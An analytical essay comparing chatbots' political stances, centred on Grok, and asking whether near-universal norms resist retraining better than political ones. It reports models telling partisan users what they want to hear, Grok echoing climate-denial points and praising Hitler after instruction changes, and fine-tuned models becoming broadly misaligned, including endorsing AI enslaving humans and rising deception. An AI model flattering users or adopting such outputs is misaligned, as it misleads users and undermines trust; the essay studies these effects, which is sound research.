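*PoliticsBench* provides the clearest evidence that a later version, Grok 4.1, differs from other models. Three judge models scored each answer in 20 roleplays on ten traits, which were weighted and summed to a total between −100 (right) and +100 (left). Seven of the eight models leaned left, with averages between 25 and 39. Grok leaned right, but the paper gives three different scores for it: −22.7 in the text, −17.8 in a table of traits and −7.8 in a table of averages.

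The paper doesn't explain the differences. The −17.8 can be reproduced from Grok's trait scores and their weights. The −7.8 comes with a standard deviation of 30.8 across 20 scenarios, which gives a standard error of

$$\frac{30.8}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 6.9$$

and a 95% confidence interval from about −22 to +7. By that figure, Grok is well to the right of the other seven models, but it can't be distinguished from zero.

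The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of +15.5, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Measured from +15.5, Grok's score of −7.8 is 23 points to the right, and the other models are between 9 and 23 points to the left, with Llama the furthest. This correction relies on a single balanced answer, and Grok 4.1 was one of the three judges.

Some of Grok's score reflects how it expresses its views. The scale counts moral certainty as a right-wing trait and nuanced pragmatism as a left-wing one, so a blunt socialist would score as more right-wing on both. These two traits account for about a quarter of the gap between Grok and the average of the other models. More than half of the gap comes from Grok's lower scores for egalitarianism, openness to difference and collective responsibility, which are closer to political content.

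Grok's positions were less unusual than its score. On each of the five questions for which the paper lists the models' positions, at least one other model shared Grok's. Like Claude, it opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, and like DeepSeek, it opposed a carbon tax. All eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Claude took a different side from Grok only on the carbon tax, yet Claude's score was about +25. Five questions are too few to show how often the two agree, but two models can evidently have very different political scores without taking opposite sides on many questions.

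Grok's position varies across other tests. It was near the economic centre on the Political Compass, but left of centre in its open-ended answers and in the Washington Post's test. Grok is usually to the right of its rivals, but not consistently to the right of the centre.

### Whom Grok agrees with

Asking where Grok stands may miss the main change. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The stance scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Each version gave 150 answers to each type of user, most of them refusals to take a position. The table shows the average stance in the remaining answers, with the number of those answers in brackets.

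| User | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.24 (34) | 4.41 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 5.05 (44) | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | no answers (0) | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 1.90 (20) | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 0.00 (2) | 0.83 (24) |

Grok 3 told both liberals and conservatives what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 still did this with conservatives but no longer with strong liberals. Its answers to moderate liberals didn't change, and its answers to moderate conservatives moved towards supporting legal abortion, so this wasn't a uniform shift to the right.

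Across all users, the average stance fell from 5.7 for Grok 3 to 3.6 for Grok 4.3. If Grok 4.3 had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been about 4.5. Roughly two-fifths of the fall comes from Grok 4.3 answering conservatives more often, and the rest comes from changes in the answers themselves. If refusals count as 5, the average falls only from 5.10 to 4.72, so the change barely shows in a simple average.

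The counts are small, and they contain even less information because up to three answers come from the same conversation. A single judge, GPT-5.5, scored both versions. Timoneda collected the February conversations before registering the study's design, and none of them involve users who didn't reveal their politics. Grok 4.3 almost always refused to take a side with users like that, but Grok 3's default stance on abortion is unknown, and nobody can measure it now because xAI has withdrawn the model.

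A similar difference appears between Grok and an OpenAI model. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gave Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini requests that Claude had written to resemble real ones from chat logs. Human annotators found these about as realistic as the real ones. Three other models judged each answer's lean on a scale from −2 to +2. The table covers requests for the model's opinion, with about 50 in each cell. In the table, a positive number means a lean towards the side named in the first column.

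| Subject and side | GPT, neutral user | Grok, neutral user | GPT, user on that side | Grok, user on that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change: faster action | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Russia and Ukraine: Ukraine | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Immigration: more openness | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Israel and Palestine: Palestinians | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Grok and GPT were nearly the same with neutral users, but GPT went along much further with users who favoured a side. Grok was also more willing to write for the right. When users asked for texts that played down climate change, Grok's answers scored 1.56 out of 2 in that direction, while GPT's scored 1.00.

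Both studies suggest that Grok differs from its rivals mainly in how it responds to partisan users, and less in what it volunteers. Neither study used the prompts from xAI's consumer products, so by 2026 the difference probably came from the model itself. In July 2025, the Times found little distinctive about Grok without its prompts. But the Times used survey questions, which don't reveal the user's politics, so it might have missed the same difference.

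### Biographies that lean towards their subjects

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, shows what Grok writes when there is no user to agree with. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. A biography's lean is the difference between the two, averaged over its sentences.

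In February 2026, about nine in ten Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats, it was about half. This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but the politicians' voting records explain it better. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard score x, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal voting record to about +1 for the most conservative. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was on average

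$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227\,x$$

where a positive shift is a move to the right. For a conservative with a score of 0.5, the formula gives a shift of 0.18 to the right. For a liberal with a score of −0.5, it gives 0.05 to the left. Grokipedia therefore stretches the spectrum in both directions, though not equally. The constant, 0.067, is the part that looks like a general lean to the right.

Koch and Posztos also checked for signs of Musk's personal interests. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference that chance could easily produce.

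Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which would be another form of accommodation, towards the subject instead of the user. However, the classifier can't distinguish endorsing a position from describing it, and Grokipedia may describe positions more. They also didn't have another company's model write the same biographies, so the stretching may be common to language models in general and unrelated to xAI's politics.

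### Why some stances stayed in place

The similarity between Grok and GPT on climate change and Ukraine is the best evidence of a stance that xAI's efforts didn't change, but most of it is weak. With neutral users, the two models were just as close on immigration and on Israel and Palestine, because both gave balanced answers, and models that avoid taking sides don't share a stance in any interesting sense. Ukraine is a slightly better case, since both models still leaned a little towards Ukraine when users took Russia's side (0.32 for GPT and 0.35 for Grok).

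The wording of the questions can also create agreement. When Chalkidis used fixed templates to request information about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", GPT leaned 1.63 towards faster action and Grok 1.59. With realistic requests, the figures were 0.39 and 0.34. The template implies that a response is needed, which seems to have moved both models' answers towards faster action.

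Climate change is still the most persuasive example, because both models leaned the same way on realistic requests. In Timoneda's main experiment, Grok 4.3 also scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with climate science when the user had revealed nothing, but only 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that an earlier version, Grok 3, had already combined the two tendencies. It treated NASA as an authority on the climate but added that, according to sceptics, adapting is cheaper than cutting emissions drastically.

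The models may give similar answers on climate science because of the evidence. A model that learns to predict scientific text and answer factual questions has to represent the finding that humans are warming the planet, whatever its owner's politics. This would also explain why Grok 4.1 could oppose a carbon tax in *PoliticsBench*, since climate science doesn't settle whether to tax carbon. The explanation works less well for Ukraine. Russia's invasion is a fact, but whether the West should keep paying for Ukraine's defence depends on values as well as facts.

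Shared training data would produce almost the same pattern. Text on the web is much more uniform about the causes of warming than about taxes, so models that merely absorbed the majority view would also agree about warming and vary on taxes. Researchers would need to separate these explanations with factual questions on which most of the web is wrong but the evidence is available to the model. If Grok and its rivals gave the answers supported by the evidence, shared text would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

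xAI's own choices are a third possibility. It may never have tried to change what Grok says about the causes of warming or about Ukraine, or it may have trained Grok to give balanced answers there, as OpenAI says it does with ChatGPT.

### What one developer can't settle

These explanations are hard to separate because outsiders see only the result of xAI's work. In a simple model, the change in stance i is

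$$\Delta_i = k_i\, e_i$$

where e_i is the effort that the developer directs at the stance and k_i is its malleability. Suppose that Grok moves two points to the right on taxes and not at all on climate change. The climate stance may be rigid (k is zero), or xAI may have left it alone (e is zero). In a fine-tuning experiment, the researchers choose e and can calculate k. With Grok, both are unknown.

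Successful changes are more informative than failures. The reversal on political violence shows that a new prompt was enough to change that answer, while the climate results leave open whether enough training would change those answers. A successful change can still be accidental, and Timoneda makes clear that the abortion results can't show whether xAI intended them. xAI presumably changed much else about the model between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, including its size, data and general training.

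Musk's public complaints are a rough substitute for e. Researchers could list the subjects he has complained about, predict that Grok will move most on those, and test each new version against the list and against rival models. If Grok moved just as much on subjects he never mentioned, the movement would look more like a side effect.

Outsiders can also record when Grok changes, before xAI withdraws the older version. Kröger and Barkett propose asking a model the same open questions on two dates, converting the answers into lists of numbers and comparing the averages. They then shuffle the answers between the two dates many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large. When they rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, the test detected all 37 altered cases and raised no false alarms in 13 unaltered ones. Even typing errors in a prompt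 can trigger such a test, so a person still has to check whether the change is political.

To measure how easily training can change Grok's political stances, researchers would need copies of the model from before and after any political training, along with the examples used in that training. Only xAI has these. Even with them, researchers would learn only whether a stance survived one company's methods, in a model that probably learned from much the same web text as its rivals.

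## Whether near-universal values hold better than political ones

A small amount of training can change a model's political stances, but this is evidence that the stances are shallow only if deeper values would take more training to change. Suppose that a certain amount of training changes 90% of shared defaults. If it also changes 90% of convergent values, seeing a stance change doesn't help us tell which kind it is. If it changes only 30% of them, seeing the change triples the odds that the stance is a shared default (0.9/0.3). Experiments on political stances alone can't measure how many convergent values would change.

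Thin norms are the natural comparison for political stances, because people who call a chatbot's view of the minimum wage shallow rarely want to say the same of its opposition to torture. If both shift equally easily, the ease of shifting them doesn't show that the political stances are shallow. One weakness of the comparison is that models learned thin norms from the same web text as everything else, so these norms could be shared defaults too. But if any of a chatbot's values are convergent, the norms that nearly everyone endorses are among the most likely to be.

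### Six chatbots and a persistent user

Timoneda compared contested and settled topics under the same conversational pressure, and registered the design before collecting the data. The contested topics were abortion and Catalan independence. The settled topics were climate change, which has a scientific answer, and the moral status of Nazism, which has a moral one. Pineapple on pizza served as a harmless control. The scripted users had randomly assigned views, such as strongly conservative or undecided on abortion, and sympathetic or neutral towards the Nazi period. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user.

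Users pressed for a direct answer but never asked for a particular one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers and agreed with each other 94% of the time. They counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either, and scored the rest from 0 to 10. Both judges were among the six systems tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone.

The table shows how far each system's stance moved towards the user per step on a five-step scale of users, from one extreme to the other. For Nazism, it instead shows the score with a sympathetic user, where 10 is full condemnation.

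| System | Abortion: refusals | Abortion: points per step | Climate change: points per step | Nazism: score with a sympathetic user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.03 | 9.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.01 | 9.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | no answers | 0.20 | 10.00 |

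On abortion, GPT's average answer ranged from 8.4 (legal in nearly all cases) for strong liberals to 4.8 for strong conservatives. DeepSeek answered less often, but its average fell further, from 8.2 to 0.1. The high refusal rates make most of these figures uncertain. When Timoneda gave every refusal the score that would most weaken the pattern, only GPT's shift on abortion remained.

A system could also refuse to answer after it had taken a side. DeepSeek and Mistral declined to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but their replies during the earlier small talk had moved steadily towards the user's view.

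A system's behaviour on one of the two contested topics didn't reliably predict its behaviour on the other. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone equally, DeepSeek answered most users and agreed with them, and Grok leaned towards keeping Catalonia in Spain whoever asked. On pizza, all six systems moved strongly towards the user. Since all six can adapt to the user, Timoneda interprets their restraint on politics as a policy, whether the developer chose it or it emerged from training.

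All six systems condemned Nazism. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral barely moved. Timoneda also counts Gemma as firm, but this is partly because it avoided taking a position with sceptics nearly half the time. When it did answer, it kept to the scientific consensus. Grok was the exception. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down the severity, and about a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved it back towards the scientific consensus, by an average of 0.85 points each time.

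### Clear cases and contested ones

The results for climate change and Nazism may have different causes. A model can hold to climate science because measurements and scientific papers support it. No measurement settles whether Nazism was wrong, so of the two topics, only Nazism tests a thin norm. It is also one of the easiest tests, because web text condemns Nazism more consistently than almost anything else and every developer has a commercial reason to make sure its chatbot does too. Even so, Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after its developer changed its instructions, so the norm's stability in ordinary conversation depends on the instructions a developer gives the model.

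*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on less notorious moral questions, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the wording changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about as often as the models contradicted themselves on identical text. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. The changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. How firmly models hold a verdict in conversation therefore seems to depend on how clear the case is, and their answers to political questions may be less stable simply because people disagree about those questions.

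A model can give very consistent answers to a questionnaire and still give way to the person asking, and training it to argue better about morality doesn't necessarily make it firmer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small Gemma model for good arguments about dilemmas taken from classic novels. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But when the same conflict was told from either side, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

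### Retraining that damages shared norms

Norms that survive a hostile conversation can be much weaker under retraining. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comments or explanations. On selected questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and praised Nazi ideology. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

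Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples imply as well as their content. Similarly, in the political experiments, training on a few answers about music moved stances on crime and schools. In both cases, the training may have changed the kind of character the model writes as, and many values changed along with it.

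The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on how developers add norms during post-training. Adding text about good behaviour to pretraining doesn't seem to help much either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on different mixtures of text about AI. The model given extra text about well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but narrow harmful training still misaligned it.

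Other kinds of data have similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still misalign it.

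Safety behaviour is fragile in the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which small amounts of further training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

These results show that training can weaken thin norms, but not that it easily reverses them. Four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, and models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the model and the questions. When Domingues and colleagues put Betley's original eight questions to eight open models trained on insecure code, the average rate was 0.00.

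### Which norms give way first

Domingues and colleagues trained the eight models with one recipe on each of 13 datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{after}) - r_b(\text{before})}{1 - r_b(\text{before})}$$

where r_b is the share of answers that show behaviour b. Zero means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, the shift was 0.43 for deception, 0.24 for discrimination, 0.23 for hostility to humans and 0.05 for help with weapons of mass destruction. Harmless training on the same prompts had almost no effect, so this wasn't just a result of further training.

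Training therefore changes some thin norms more than others, so the result of a comparison with politics could depend on which norm the researchers choose. The figure for deception needs care because the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of these test questions before the training. If the starting rate is 58%, a shift of 0.43 is a rise of 18 percentage points.

The shift varied even more between models than between norms. It averaged 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, but only 0.08 and 0.001 for the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. Newer models may resist this kind of training better, but Domingues and colleagues suspect their method barely reached the parts of Qwen3.8 that matter, because of its unusual architecture. A slightly older model in the same family, Qwen3.6 27B, did become badly misaligned in another experiment.

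Some of the reported ease of moving norms back and forth also comes from differences in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples appeared to remove the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again. Political fine-tuning experiments need the same check, since left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral answers can also differ in length or format.

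### Facts under retraining

Climate change can't stand in for a thin norm, because facts may respond differently to retraining than norms do. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave similar wrong answers to open questions, but when offered a choice of answers, it still gave the correct one a higher probability, which shows that the training hadn't removed its knowledge.

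By contrast, GPT-4.1's political stances changed even in forced choices after it was trained on right-leaning economics answers. If the difference is general, training that ended a model's support for a carbon tax would leave its knowledge of climate science intact. The two experiments used different models and data, though, so this is tentative.

The evidence on norms is mixed. Betley and colleagues tracked a Qwen model's multiple-choice probabilities as they trained it on insecure code, and the probability of the misaligned options rose steadily. But those options could still have been less likely than the acceptable ones. A closer parallel would be an experiment that trains a model to defend cruelty in open answers, then checks whether it still ranks cruelty as wrong when it chooses from a list.

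Teaching a model falsehoods can also damage its norms. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the cause is a conflict between what the model writes and what it still represents as true. To test this, they trained the model on false versions of 12 recent events, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and a probe suggested that they also made the model believe the false versions more.

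This fits their explanation, but instructions never to admit a falsehood may also have left traces of dishonesty in the training answers. If their explanation is right, retraining a model on contested political questions, which have no agreed true answer, should damage its other norms less than retraining it on false facts. Researchers could test this by adding a misalignment questionnaire to a political fine-tuning experiment. One model has already made a genetic claim about race and IQ after economics training, which is a warning sign.

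### Moral foundations across models

Broader moral priorities lie between thin norms and policy stances. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In the United States, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

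Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenes, on a scale from 0 to 4, in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. A teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway in a scene about care, and an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year in one about loyalty. The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as a representative sample of Americans. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

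Models and people can agree that several things are wrong while disagreeing about how much each matters, and that disagreement has a political direction. For most developers, the more capable models were further from the human average and put more weight on care, fairness and liberty. The more capable models could be converging, but models from the same developer also clustered together, which suggests that training influenced the results. Kirgis suggests that the models may be lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The study can't show which stage of training produced the differences.

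Looking inside the models doesn't separate moral values from political ones either. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of 14 base models and assistants and found a separate direction for each of five moral foundations. The directions were present after pretraining, and post-training changed some of them. Adding a direction as the model ran shifted its moral judgements predictably. Tam's partisan direction in Llama could also change what that model wrote, so this method can work for both a moral concept and a party difference.

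Models' moral and political views are also hard to change separately. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) conditioned models on utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall consequences. When the conditioning used real-world dilemmas, the models' political positions shifted by about 2.4 points on the economic axis and 2.0 on the social axis. When it used abstract statements, they shifted in much the same direction, but mainly on the social axis. Training meant to change only a moral norm may therefore change political stances too.

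### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have given the same model equal amounts of training against a near-universal norm and against a political stance. The closest is *Do LLMs Have Values?*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest intervention that will shift each of ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Some need only a prompt, while others need retraining. This comes close to measuring how hard each value is to change, but the ten values are priorities that people hold to different degrees, not norms like the ban on torture or stances on particular laws.

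Prompting studies have more often applied the same treatment to different values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas between the same ten values and told them to argue for one side or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most when told to support it, least when told to oppose it, and somewhere between when told neither. This worked for benevolence as well as tradition. Prompts that framed a value negatively changed the expression of some values less than others. For political values, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports that authoritarian prompts pushed all seven of its models past the midpoint of a scale from authority to liberty. The models in both studies were following instructions,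 so their answers reveal little about which values they would keep by default.

The retraining results for GPT-4.1 do not show whether near-universal norms are harder to shift than political stances. It took 200 economics answers to move the model's politics and 6,000 coding tasks, 30 times as many examples, to make about half of its answers misaligned. But nobody looked for the smallest number of coding tasks that would work. The economics answers also contained arguments for political positions, while the code contained no arguments at all. A fair test would use arguments against the norm and arguments against the stance, in equal numbers and at equal length, with harmless training as a control.

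In conversation, models stick to thin norms and settled facts better than to contested political stances. Retraining can change all three, at least in what the model writes, and nobody has measured which changes first. Resistance in conversation can differ from resistance to retraining because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. A model may resist a Nazi sympathiser because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo both that resistance and the norm. Timoneda's results therefore can't show how much training it would take to change a system's answers about Nazism.

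Even with equal doses, the result would depend on how researchers measure movement. Suppose that a model rejects cruelty in 99% of forced choices and supports a carbon tax in 70%, and that equal training reduces these figures to 90% and 30%. The political stance has reversed and the norm has survived. But the pressure on an answer is easier to compare in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of the original answer. On this scale the norm moved by 2.4 and the stance by only 1.7. The norm survived because it started further from the midpoint, even though the training moved it more. Researchers would need to report both the distance moved and the dose needed for a reversal. They wouldn't have to teach a model to praise cruelty to do this, since a thin norm with lower stakes, such as returning a lost wallet, would serve just as well.

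## Does easy retraining show that the agreement is shallow?

People often treat the ease of retraining as proof that chatbots' political agreement is shallow, though nobody has measured whether near-universal norms would hold out longer. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Neutrality interventions moved the models' political stances.
2. The interventions were cheap.
3. Convergent values would have resisted.
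4. So the agreement is a shared default.

A stance can be both a shared default and a convergent value, because the first term describes how the models actually came to agree and the second describes what would have happened with separate data and methods. Two pupils who copy from the same answer sheet agree because of the sheet, but they might have worked out the same answers without it. The conclusion is therefore only worth arguing for if it means that the agreement is merely a default, which separately built models would not reproduce. Read this way, the conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true.

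### Moving a stance or only its expression

The claim that neutrality interventions moved the stances combines two bodies of evidence that barely overlap. Developers who have trained commercial models for neutrality report how the models write, not which options they pick when forced to choose. Researchers have measured forced choices, but mostly after training models towards one side. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* is a rare exception. It found that training GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers made the model choose left-leaning options less often, though most of the lean remained.

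In other cases, training may have changed only what a model says. Tam found that Llama's assistant version wrote balanced text although a partisan direction remained inside it. She also suggests that the tests could produce the lean, because a model that has to pick an option may happen to pick ones that the test scores as progressive. If so, the model had no stance for retraining to change. But models also leaned left in open-ended answers, so the test format can't fully explain the lean.

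Forced choices may also be too inconsistent to count as values. In an experiment by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, a language model wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and checked whether the share of wins ever fell as the outcome improved:

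$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

where p₁ is the worst version's share of wins against one alternative and p₇ is the best version's. On average, across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these series never fell. The models weren't confused about which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions about 97% of the time.

This test is strict, because a single small dip fails a series. However, a series passes if it never changes, so the test also rewards models that don't respond to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but the fewest series with a statistically clear upward trend.

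The differences between subjects are more useful. Among models that reasoned before answering, 89% of the series about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in human writing on subjects that divide people. They didn't test policy proposals, but abortion and gun control are probably closer to personal freedom than to saving species. On such questions, a model may have no settled value that would make it hard to retrain. The agreement would then be shallow, but we could tell that from the incoherence without retraining the model.

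### What a low price measures

How easily a stance can be changed depends on the model as well as the stance, so the small number of training examples needed, two hundred, may partly reflect the model. Bianchi (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tried to shift models' political answers with prompts. Small and older models responded weakly or erratically, while newer frontier models adapted reliably. System prompts did little, but examples in the user's message produced large shifts, especially on economic freedom. When the questions were reversed in meaning, most models' answers shifted in unexpected ways, perhaps because the models had seen the questionnaire in training, so the exact figures are doubtful. But the pattern agrees with Bernardelle and colleagues' finding that larger models in the same family can respond more strongly to an explicit political persona.

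The most capable models probably shift most easily because they are better at inferring which answers are wanted from a prompt or a set of examples, not because their values are the shallowest. These two studies used prompts, but it's also doubtful that easy fine-tuning shows shallow values, since a model that learns quickly can also pick up new answers quickly.

The amount of retraining needed may also depend on its direction. Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning. Training a later copy on data matched to an earlier one produced a lower loss than training the earlier copy on data matched to the later one, which suggests that it is easier to return a model to an earlier state than to move it to a later one. If a model was politically closer to the centre before post-training, as some studies of base models suggest, returning it to the centre could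 take little retraining for the same reason.

It is unknown how much training developers needed to make their models politically neutral. Anthropic describes its character training but doesn't say how many examples or how much computing time the political traits took. The claim that neutrality took little training therefore comes from academic experiments on other models.

### The judge and the surgeon

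Suppose a judge has opposed torture all her adult life. She has read its defenders, answered their arguments and lost a promotion over her view. A surgeon then operates on her with a device that can reverse any conviction in ten minutes, and she wakes up in favour of torture. The operation would take just as long on a man who opposes torture only because his parents did. Its speed shows that the device is powerful, but doesn't show that the judge's conviction was shallow or that other thoughtful people wouldn't reach it.

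Although supervised fine-tuning uses text, it is more like surgery than persuasion because it doesn't depend on the model finding the text convincing. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable, whether they contain good arguments, bad arguments or none. For example, the insecure code that led GPT-4o to write that AIs should enslave humans contained no argument for doing so. If 200 short essays on economics had changed the judge's mind about prisons, we would think that she had held her earlier views loosely, but a change in a model's answers after fine-tuning doesn't by itself support the same conclusion.

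Putting arguments in a prompt is closer to persuasion than retraining is, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-4.1 only partly fits the idea that a model's answers can be changed on one political topic without affecting the others. Right-leaning economics answers in its prompt hardly changed its other political answers, but left-leaning ones did change them.

### Resisting and arriving

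A value is convergent if models with different data and training methods tend to end up with it when nobody trains them towards it. This definition doesn't include how much training it takes to overturn the value, so a convergent value need not resist retraining.

A trait can be hard to change without being widely shared, and the reverse is also possible. An adult's native accent is hard to change, but people who grow up elsewhere don't develop it. Nearly all children develop much the same way of walking, yet a pebble in the shoe changes it at once, and it returns when the pebble is gone.

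Developers can also affect how well a value lasts by choosing when to teach it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models taught certain values from the start of pretraining with models trained in other ways. The researchers then trained all of them on 60,000 samples of educational text about chemistry. Every model's scores on two tests of values fell. The models taught early still scored highest, but they had also scored highest beforehand, so they may not have resisted the chemistry training any better. Nor were they clearly better protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The success rate of these attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% after the chemistry training, but was about 2% when the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry text. How long a behaviour lasts therefore depends partly on the later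 training data, which has nothing to do with whether other models would arrive at the same behaviour.

Evidence about whether models arrive at the same political stance has to come from training that wasn't aimed at that stance. Terry's training on sports teams moved political answers in no clear partisan direction, but it also made the models less coherent, so we can infer little from it about where a competent model would end up. Bhatia and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that training the same base model on two ordinary collections of example answers led to different positions on immigration. This is evidence against convergence on immigration, regardless of how hard either position would be to reverse.

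### How far the odds should move

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let D be the hypothesis that a stance is merely a default, V the hypothesis that it is a convergent value, and E the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(V \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(V)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid V)}$$

Suppose that easy retraining is 95% likely if the stance is a default and 90% likely if it is a convergent value. All the figures in this example are invented. The last fraction is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who starts at even odds should end up only 51% confident that the stance is a default.

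A critic could say that 90% is too high. If it were 30%, the same evidence would raise confidence in the default to 76%, so most of the disagreement is about one number that researchers haven't measured.

Repeating the experiment wouldn't help much. If fine-tuning can overwrite almost anything, one success predicts the next under either hypothesis, so the results wouldn't be independent. Even ten independent results with the original figures would raise confidence only to 63%.

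A different experiment could move the odds much further. Suppose researchers build three capable models from unrelated bodies of writing and ask each the same yes-or-no political question. If today's shared answer is a default, each new model might match it about half the time, so all three would match it 12.5% of the time. If the answer is a convergent value, suppose all three would match it 70% of the time, which allows for a model too weak to reach it.

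| Result | Probability if merely a default | Probability if a convergent value | Confidence in the default, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stance shifts easily | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The stance resists | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| All three new models match | 12.5% | 70% | 15% |
| At least one doesn't match | 87.5% | 30% | 74% |

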